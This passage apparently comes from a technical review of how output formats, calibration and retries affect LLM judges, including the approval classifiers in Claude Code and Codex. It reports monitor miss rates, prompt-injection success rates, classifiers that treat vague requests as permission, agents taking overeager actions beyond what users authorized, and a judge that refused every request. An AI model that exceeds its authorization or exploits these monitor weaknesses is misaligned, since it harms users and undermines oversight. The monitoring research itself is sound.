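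The extra fields helped. Removing the written confidence raised costs by about 5% to 15%, and removing the "inconclusive" labels clearly raised them for two Gemini models. On a set of 1,500 videos the gains were smaller, and three open models gained nothing. Bachar and colleagues left written reasoning out of their main results because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration. Their cost measure also treats all mistakes alike, but an approval system would need to give more weight to dangerous actions it lets through.

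A confidence threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that decides a case alone only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. Without calibration training, the guard's confidence shifted between types of input, and it would have referred most cases. It scored well on the cases it decided alone, but only because they were easy.

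## Does a fixed format make verdicts more consistent?

A consistent verdict can mean one that software can always read, one that stays the same across repeated runs, or one that stays the same when the question is asked in a different format. A fixed format clearly makes verdicts easier for software to read. There is much less evidence that it makes them more repeatable, and changing the format can itself change the verdict.

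### Can software read the verdict?

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* asked 37 models for a two-way verdict, such as harmful or not harmful, in four formats. The verdict could appear in double brackets anywhere in the reply, in a JSON object surrounded by other text, in a reply containing only JSON, or at the very end of an explanation. Nearly all models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and the embedded JSON. Only a few consistently returned JSON alone, and the results for verdicts at the end were mixed. The two reliable formats are more forgiving because a program can search for the brackets or the JSON object and ignore any extra words.

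That test used only 15 texts, all harmless so that no model would refuse to judge them. On the full datasets, most of the 12 models that remained formatted about 99% of their replies correctly. But with the longest prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74% to 85% of their replies correctly when judging attempts to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Some models refused to judge harmful texts. Others invented the label `somewhat_similar` when the only choices were similar and not similar.

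Longer schemas fail more often. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* examined 3,997 attempts by nine models to fill in JSON with entities, facts, answers and a confidence score. The prompt described the schema, but nothing enforced it. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrapped all 475 of its first attempts in a Markdown code fence. Removing the fence fixed only 45% of Haiku's fenced replies. Most of the remaining replies also broke a length limit.

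The strictness of the schema affects these failure rates as much as the model does. When the researcher rechecked 178 stored Claude Sonnet 4.6 replies against higher length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Only 8 of the study's 1,126 failures were classed as a value outside a fixed list. A judge is therefore more likely to exceed the length limit on its `reason` field than to choose an invalid `decision`, but a strict parser would reject the whole object either way.

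Enforcing the schema largely solves this problem. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for all five models, up from between 78.6% and 92.9%, though the models still made mistakes such as leaving out a function call they should have made. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts, but could read almost all of its verdicts with an enforced schema. The 24% is unusually high. Ayyagari had set the model's thinking to the minimum, and the model apparently often repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

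Teams need to check that the schema is being enforced. Han and Kim found that a provider's batch service ignored one documented field for passing a schema. None of 20 test outputs followed the schema, compared with all 20 when they used a different field. A simple check of the scores had missed the problem.

Free text can also be machine-readable if the parser is good. Chun and Elkins tried several text patterns on each free-text reply and extracted a decision from every one, compared with only 96% of the JSON replies.

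A label may fit the required format without describing the case. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biology research questions, one judge labelled 58.1% of replies "non-responsive". When the researchers read the affected replies, they found long technical answers.

### Do repeated runs agree?

Ayyagari had each judge compare the same two answers ten times. The verdicts varied even at temperature zero. Ayyagari measured this with a flip rate:

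> flip rate = pairs of runs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs of runs

Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge blocks the backup deletion in seven runs and approves it in three, 21 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 47%. Averaged over all comparisons, the rates were much lower:

| Judge | Free-text verdict | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2% and 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.86% and 2.89% | 0.13% |

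The free-text column has two figures because Ayyagari ran the test with the answers in both orders. The table can't show that the schema helped. Both judges were more consistent in the schema runs, but those runs compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4 on 500 prompts, and many of those choices were probably easier than the free-text ones, which compared two Gemini models on 80 prompts. Comparisons on identical cases are hard to find.

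There is little reason to expect masking alone to make verdicts more consistent, since it leaves the relative odds of "approve" and "block" unchanged when the model chooses between them. With an enforced schema, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had flip rates of 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud services run models, for instance from small rounding differences when a server processes several requests together. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) likewise found that answers to reasoning problems varied at temperature zero, and that fixing the prompt and parser corrected systematic errors but not this variation.

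Other judges have given fairly consistent verdicts in JSON. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* repeated its tests five times at temperature zero, and agreement was at least 95.54% for every combination of model and prompt. All of these judges answered in JSON, so the paper has no free-text figure for comparison.

Difficult cases produce more disagreement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature one. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight questions, but went against its majority in more than 20% of runs on eight others. Some of this variation may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomized. On average, it took 11 runs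 for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

### When high agreement means little

If nearly every verdict is the same, two runs will agree often even if the judge pays no attention to the case. A judge that approved 95% of requests at random would agree with itself 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

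The random judge has a kappa of zero. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports a similar result for a real judge that scored 57 clinical interactions twice. It gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16, presumably because it gave almost every interaction the same risk level. Its scores for whether the advice followed policy matched less often, 84% of the time, but had a kappa of 0.79. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that usually answer "safe". This problem matters less for the 95.54% figure, because those datasets had similar numbers of positive and negative cases.

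The steadier of two judges can also be the worse one. Here are two invented judges that each assess four requests ten times:

| Request | Correct verdict | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only backups | Block | 10 approve | 8 block, 2 approve |
| Send a private key to an unknown server | Block | 10 approve | 9 block, 1 approve |
| Clear a temporary cache | Approve | 10 approve | 9 approve, 1 block |
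| List the files in a folder | Approve | 10 approve | 10 approve |
| **Pairs of runs that agree** | | 100% | 81% |
| **Correct verdicts** | | 50% | 90% |

Judge A never changes its mind and approves every dangerous request.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap when a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. For the Hausa stories, the passages it marked in different runs matched with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Against the passages people marked, the score was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.46 on the most lenient measure. In Han and Kim's tests, clearer rubrics increased agreement among judges but not between judges and people.

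### Do equivalent formats agree?

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Gemma model gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The answers could both be right if the model's cut-off for "similar" is above 3, but a program that treated a 3 as similar would get a different verdict from each format.

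The researchers think that models form one judgement and then convert it into the requested format, and that the conversion is the fragile step. To test this, they recorded a model's internal activity just before it gave a top rating, then copied that activity into the model as it processed a yes-or-no prompt it would normally answer "No". If both formats use the same judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". With Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. With Gemma-3-27B, it changed 97% of the time on one task but at most about 5% of the time on the others. The larger model's conversion step may work with a narrower range of internal activity, as Feldhus and colleagues suggest, but the model may also judge differently in each format.

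The largest reported differences between formats come from tasks that involve extracting names or other details from text. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on seven benchmarks of this kind. The choice between JSON, XML and simple key-value pairs changed F1 scores by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Extraction has more chances for error than a single verdict because the model must find and label several items. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that smaller models were more sensitive to the choice of format, even with constrained decoding.

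Some disagreement between formats is ordinary variation between runs. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate this variation from the effect of rewording a prompt. They give a judge each of two equivalent prompts twice, then subtract its rate of agreement on the same prompt from its rate of agreement across the two prompts. The same method would work for formats. If a judge's free-text and JSON verdicts match on 88% of requests, and repeated runs in the same format match on 93%, the change of format accounts for about 5 points of the 12-point disagreement.

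Across 25 judges, rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, about three times the next largest. The researchers don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time, because such a judge has little agreement left to lose and can appear unaffected by the wording. Yagubyan did not correct for self-disagreement in this way, and found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, apparently 5 of 20. Some of those close calls might have changed without the rewording.

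### What to do with unreadable answers

A comparison between formats also depends on how the researchers treat answers they can't read. Suppose a free-text judge assesses 20 dangerous and 80 harmless requests. It blocks 12 of the dangerous ones, approves 2 and gives unreadable answers to 6. It approves 66 of the harmless ones, blocks 8 and gives unreadable answers to 6. If the team reruns the unreadable cases, the judge approves 3 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the harmless ones.

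| Treatment of unreadable answers | False approval rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 14% (2 of 14) | 11% (8 of 74) |
| Count them as refusals of the action | 10% (2 of 20) | 17.5% (14 of 80) |
| Retry until readable | 25% (5 of 20) | 11% (9 of 80) |
| Count them as errors | 40% (8 of 20) | 17.5% (14 of 80) |

Now suppose a JSON judge gives readable answers to all 100 requests, with a false approval rate of 15% and a false block rate of 10%. If the team drops the unreadable free-text answers, the two judges look almost equally good. If the team counts them as refusals, the JSON judge approves more of the dangerous requests than the free-text judge does. If the team retries them, the JSON judge approves far fewer. Each comparison is correct for a system that handles unreadable answers that way, but no live system can drop a request, because it has to either allow or block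 the action.

Retries make approval more likely because each one gives the request another chance. If every attempt has the same probability *a* of approval and *u* of being unreadable, and the system blocks the action after *k* unreadable attempts:

> chance of approval = a × (1 + u + u² + … + uᵏ⁻¹)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of approval and a 50% chance of an unreadable answer, retrying unreadable answers raises the total chance of approval from 10% with one attempt to 17.5% with up to three. Retrying also reduces false blocks, so it may still be worthwhile. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, retries with the error message produced valid output in 451 of the 475 cases where Haiku's first attempt failed. The study did not measure whether the content was correct.

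*JMed48k* (2026), a medical licensing benchmark, counts unreadable answers as errors so that models can't raise their scores by declining hard questions. This makes sense in an exam, but in an approval system that fails closed, it would count a dangerous action blocked by an unreadable answer as a false approval.

Published results can depend heavily on how unreadable replies are handled. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a judge's earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Of 84,088 replies, 7.09% were unreadable, mostly from two models that often gave conditional answers starting with phrases such as "This depends on". The share was 9.7% in new conversations and 6.3% after a series of mostly "no" verdicts, so dropping these replies affected the two groups differently. Temkit reported an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Counting the unreadable replies as whichever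 verdicts would shrink or enlarge the effect most changed it to 0.025 or 0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly twice the reported one.

Missing verdicts can also be hard to notice. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge, a Claude model, refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The software averaged the other four scores and initially gave no sign that any were missing. The researchers then changed their reports to show how many answers the judge scored and how often it refused.

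## What do deployed approval systems show?

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now let a model approve actions that users previously approved themselves, and both companies have published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. People who approve that often tend to stop reading closely, so asking them offered less protection than it seemed to.

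### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the prompts with an approval classifier. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check, but shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. In the backup case, it would receive the request to free up some space and the deletion command, but not the file listing that led the agent to the backups.

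The first stage outputs a single token without reasoning, either "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. Its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is "no", the action runs immediately. If it is "yes", the same model gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. This second verdict determines whether the action runs.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

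Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together, using a version of the classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | False approvals, 52 real overeager actions | False approvals, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

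### What the second stage changed

The table gives the error rates of the whole system. The second stage's own behavior follows from the difference between the rows:

> share of flagged actions cleared = (share flagged by the first stage − share still blocked at the end) ÷ share flagged by the first stage
>
> harmless actions: (8.5 − 0.4) ÷ 8.5 = 95%
>
> real overeager actions: (93.4 − 83) ÷ 93.4 = 11%
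>
> synthetic data leaks: (98.2 − 94.3) ÷ 98.2 = 4%

The second stage was good at telling harmless actions from dangerous ones. If it had cleared 95% of flagged actions at random, auto mode would have approved about 96% of the overeager actions instead of 17%.

The 17% is imprecise because it represents only 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% is based on only five or six cleared actions, so the true share could plausibly be between about 5% and 24%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. That figure may also be too low, because Anthropic used the same set of examples to tune the first stage. The set can also include only actions that somebody noticed.

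In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to free up some space has not agreed to lose the only backups, but the request is related to the deletion, so the classifier has to judge whether it amounts to permission.

### Why this isn't a clean test of format

The two stages in the table differ in their instructions as well as their output format. The first stage, which gave a bare verdict, was told to lean toward blocking. The second, which wrote out its reasoning, was not. That difference could explain some of the fall in false blocks even if the model had written no reasoning, so the table alone doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge more permissive.

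The second stage receives only actions that the first stage blocked, so it can turn a block into an approval but not the reverse. Whatever its output format, it cannot increase false blocks or reduce false approvals. A second stage that decided by coin toss would cut false blocks from 8.5% to about 4% and raise false approvals on the overeager actions from 6.6% to 53%.

The second stage distinguished dangerous actions from safe ones well, which fits the earlier evidence that some judges do better when they reason before the verdict. But this result can't show how much of the benefit came from the reasoning. A cleaner test would give both formats the same instruction and run both on every action. Reasoning might then catch some of the dangerous actions that the first stage let through.

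### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose again that 10 of every 10,000 actions that reach the classifier are dangerous. With Anthropic's rates for real actions, that gives:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |
| First stage alone | 849 | 0.7 | 91.5% |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 | 99.6% |

Approving everything has the highest accuracy, although it lets all 10 dangerous actions run.

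The second stage prevents about 809 needless blocks and approves about one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is, and the extra action could delete a scratch file or a production database. Because the sample is small, the number of dangerous actions approved with both stages could be anywhere from one to three.

The second stage also raises the share of blocks that concern a dangerous action, from about 1 in 92 with the first stage alone to about 1 in 6 with both. At the lower rate, anyone who had to review the blocks would soon start approving the blocked actions without much scrutiny.

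If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, the system would still block about 40 harmless actions but would approve a dangerous one only about once in 59,000 actions. A team could watch such a system for weeks, get many complaints about needless blocks, and have almost no evidence about its false approval rate.

### A comparison with human reviewers

An approval classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still do better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

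The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding a tester as a second check on auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

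The gap is much too large to be chance, but the test conditions probably made it wider than it would be for developers protecting their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a bad approval could not harm them. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. But real Claude Code users weren't very selective either, since by then they approved 97% of permission prompts.

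The study also substituted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A clearly dangerous command inserted into a session may be easier for a classifier to recognize than an overeager action, which usually has some connection to the user's request. Auto mode missed 11% of the substituted commands and 17% of the real overeager actions, but there were only 52 of those actions, so the difference could be chance.

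Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose their own approval mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the two-stage results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it against synthetic attacks, and its false approval rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. By November 12, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that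 people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What Codex's reviewer writes

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex, by contrast, the model reviewer judges only actions that need permission to go beyond the agent's sandbox. The sandbox is a restricted environment that by default lets the agent change files in certain folders but not use the network. If the backups were in a folder the agent could already change, the deletion would never reach the reviewer.

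When the reviewer does get a request, it has more information than Claude Code's classifier. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant commands with their output. It can also run read-only checks, such as listing a folder's contents, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

The source code for the first version, in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, gives the exact fields. For the backup case, the output might have looked like this:

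```json
{
  "risk_level": "high",
  "risk_score": 88,
  "rationale": "The user never mentioned backups, and there is no sign of another copy.",
  "evidence": [
    {"message": "free up some space", "why": "Too vague to authorize this deletion."}
  ]
}
```

The software approved any action with a score below 80 and denied the rest, so OpenAI could change the cut-off without editing the prompt. The output had no `decision` field.

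The score comes before the rationale, but the reviewer normally ran on GPT-5.4 with a low level of hidden thinking, so the order probably mattered less than it would for a model that answers immediately.

The fields could also contradict each other. According to a comment in the code, the rule approves only low- and medium-risk actions, but the code computes the verdict from `risk_score` alone. An answer with a `risk_level` of "high" and a `risk_score` of 75 would meet the test for approval. If the review failed, returned malformed output or took longer than 90 seconds, the software assigned a score of 100 and denied the action.

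Codex later changed the fields and dropped the numerical score. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* describes a review record with a status (such as approved or denied), a risk level from low to critical, a rating of how clearly the user authorized the action, and a rationale. Codex sends this record to other programs, so its fields needn't be in the order in which the model writes them.

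The authorization rating separates whether the user authorized an action from how risky it is, which the single score combined. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve an action if it is low-risk, or if it is high-risk and the user has sufficiently authorized it. The reviewer could therefore rate the backup deletion as high-risk in every case, but approve it only if the user had asked to delete those backups.

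### What OpenAI's figures measure

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how auto-review works inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

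The reported approval rate is 99.1% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions. The second figure is high mainly because of the sandbox. If the reviewer had denied all 720 requests, 92.8% of the actions would still have gone ahead.

The first figure comes from actions that users had already approved. If all those approvals were right, the reviewer's false block rate was 0.9%. But approvals from people who approve nearly everything aren't a reliable standard for judging the reviewer, and some of its denials may have been correct.

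To measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer caught, Trębacz and colleagues used tests that included many synthetic cases:

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three types of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The 99.3% covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, the share caught falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged the damage minor, and that researchers often agreed. For MonitoringBench, they count a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the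 one that does the damage.

OpenAI's Auto-review has a published false approval rate of 9.7% on overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode. These rates don't show that OpenAI's system is safer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases while Anthropic's rate came from real ones. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of Anthropic's own synthetic cases. Each company also tested its own system on data it had chosen, with its own definition of a dangerous action.

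Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the gap came from the agents, and the test left little room to measure what auto mode added. With full access instead of Auto-review, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

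### Tests by outside researchers

Independent researchers have found higher error rates on harder cases. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could end in harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent that needed no approval and used different software. On a separate set of harmless tasks, auto mode's false block rate was 3.9%. These rates don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

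*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. By then Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex's reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were routine maintenance, such as canceling jobs or deleting old files, and the requests deliberately left the limits unclear. An action counted as dangerous if it affected anything outside the answer key's list of permitted targets.

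During the tasks, the three systems approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, however, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. The answer key might allow an agent to delete only the user's own files, for example, when the user had never said so. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and had each system judge the same actions again:

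| System | False approvals, original → with limits stated | False blocks, original → with limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Adding one sentence reduced both kinds of error, which changing the cut-off can't do. Using a stronger model from the same company did not reduce false approvals for Codex or Qwen Code. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

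The samples are small, and the verdicts varied between runs. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced that classifier's model, it refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False approvals fell from 10 of the 24 actions to 1, which would have looked like a major improvement to a team that tracked only false approvals. But false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks.

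The output format may have caused those refusals. In a separate procedure based on Qwen Code's checker, Yang and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 with the original second-stage format and with one field renamed. The model apparently refused again with the original format. Anthropic warns that a field for step-by-step reasoning can make a model refuse, which may explain the refusals.

Codex's reviewer, which rates authorization and risk separately, had a different problem in that it approved some actions it had recognized the user had not permitted. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its rationale mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

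If the software had refused every action with a low authorization rating, it would have blocked these 16 actions and cut false approvals in that run from 22 of 84 (26%) to 6 (7%), with no change to the model, prompt or schema. The rule would also block any permitted action that the reviewer gave a low rating.

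## How should a format be chosen and tested before it decides approvals?

Yang and colleagues had each system judge the same actions again after adding one sentence. Because that sentence was the only planned change, they could attribute the improvement to it. A team can test an output format the same way before using it to decide approvals.

### Changing one thing at a time

These six versions of the judge in the backup case separate the four changes that can come with a switch to JSON:

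| Version | What the judge returns | Compare with | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A paragraph ending in any recommendation, such as "ask the user first" | – | – |
| B | A paragraph ending in "approve" or "block" | A | Labels |
| C | JSON with `reason`, then `decision`; nothing enforces it | B | Prompt |
| D | The same JSON, with the schema enforced | C | Decoder |
| E | Enforced JSON with only `decision` | D | Room for reasoning |
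| F | The JSON from D, with `ask_user` as a third decision | D | Labels |

The team should test every version on the same cases, with the same model, the same hidden-thinking setting and a token limit that no reply reaches. It should mix the runs of different versions, because a provider can change its service between one test and the next. It should also run one version twice to measure how many verdicts change between identical runs.

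The separation is imperfect because some wording has to change whenever a label or field does, and the judge may write less in JSON even when nothing limits the length. If the reasons in C are much shorter than those in B, the prompt has also reduced the reasoning. For a long schema, a prose prompt that asks for the same content, like the one Fan used, separates the effect of those requirements from the effect of JSON.

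For each case, the team should record whether the action would have run. "Ask the user" counts as not running, but it and unreadable replies should each have a separate column. If D approves more dangerous requests than C, the software may have blocked some of those requests in C because it could not read the judge's replies. If D gives fewer correct verdicts than C, the proof by Nguyen and colleagues suggests looking for a cause other than the mask, such as a system prompt that the provider adds or reasoning that the judge in C wrote outside the JSON.

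### A paired comparison

Suppose D and E each judge 300 dangerous requests:

| | D blocks | D approves |
|---|---|---|
| **E blocks** | 240 | 12 |
| **E approves** | 28 | 20 |

The false approval rate is 10.7% for D and 16% for E. The two versions disagree on 40 requests, and E is wrong on 28 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go against D as against E, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven:

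> p = 2 × (chance of 12 or fewer heads in 40 tosses) = 2 × 0.0083 = 0.017

The p-value is about 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such a split. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as unrelated would give about 0.055. Pairing the verdicts helps because it removes the variation between easy and hard requests. Li used the same paired test on OrderBench to compare enforced JSON with JSON that was only requested.

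The difference is 5.3 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 9. The table of versions also has five comparisons. If they were independent and no version really differed, the chance of at least one p below 0.05 would still be 23%. A common remedy is to require p below 0.01 for each comparison, and 0.017 is too high. The team could repeat the comparison of D and E on new requests.

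Running 300 requests ten times each still gives 300 independent cases, not 3,000, because runs of the same request share whatever makes it easy or hard. The harmless requests need their own paired test, because E might produce fewer false blocks, which could offset its extra false approvals.

### Why rare dangers need many cases

A judge that misses none of 300 dangerous requests in a test may still miss 1% of such requests in wider use. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The test therefore can't rule out lower rates with the usual 95% confidence. When there are no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a team would need about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss to bring it down to 0.1%.

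Ordinary traffic supplies dangerous requests slowly. If 10 in 10,000 requests are dangerous, it takes about 300,000 requests to collect 300 dangerous ones, and someone has to recognize them. Teams therefore write test cases, but these may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, missed a much smaller share of synthetic examples of data leaks than of real overeager actions. Rewording the backup deletion 300 times also doesn't produce 300 separate cases, because the rewordings mostly test one danger.

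The test should also cover the software that acts on the verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an LLM judge attached to an agent that takes food and drink orders. People found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the system's pass-or-fail gate flagged none of the conversations. A gate that misses all 23 probably catches at most 13% of such defects.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the gate never read the judge's scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The format added to the problem by offering only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. Of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation, 113 came with a failing score for "brand voice".

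### Setting the cut-off from costs

If the judge gives a probability p that an action is dangerous, the cost of each kind of error determines where to block. Approving has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false approval), and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false block). Blocking is cheaper when:

> p > cost of a false block ÷ (cost of a false block + cost of a false approval)

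If a needless block wastes $5 of a user's time and a dangerous approval costs $495 on average, the software should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, because 5 ÷ (5 + 495) is 1%. If the backup deletion has a 3% chance of being dangerous, approving it costs $14.85 on average and blocking it costs $4.85, so the software should block it even though it is probably harmless.

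This works only if about 3% of the requests that the judge rates as 3% likely to be dangerous are in fact dangerous. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5% to a group of requests of which 4% are dangerous. The software approves them all at an average cost of $19.80 each, when blocking them would have cost $4.80 each. An average calibration error of a few percentage points would be a good result for a guard model, but it is larger than the cut-off itself. Moving the cut-off also changes few decisions if written reasoning has pushed nearly every probability close to zero or one.

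Probabilities can also go wrong when a team moves from a test set to live traffic. If 20% of requests in the test set are dangerous, a judge's 50% may be perfectly calibrated there. If only 0.1% of live requests are dangerous, and the judge separates dangerous requests from safe ones equally well, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.4%, so software that relies on the 50% would block a request it should approve.

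The same costs can help choose between formats that return only "approve" or "block". Two such formats could be equally accurate on the 100-case test set, with the stricter one having a false approval rate of 15% and a false block rate of 10%, and the more permissive one having rates of 40% and 3.75%. Per 10,000 live actions, 10 of them dangerous, the stricter format's errors would cost about $5,740 and the more permissive format's about $3,850. The more permissive format is cheaper unless a dangerous approval costs more than about $1,250.

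### Correcting the flag rate

A team may also want to know how many live requests are dangerous. The share that the judge flags is a poor guide, because it leaves out the dangerous requests the judge misses and includes harmless ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the relation between the two:

> share flagged = share dangerous × (1 − false approval rate) + share harmless × false block rate
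>
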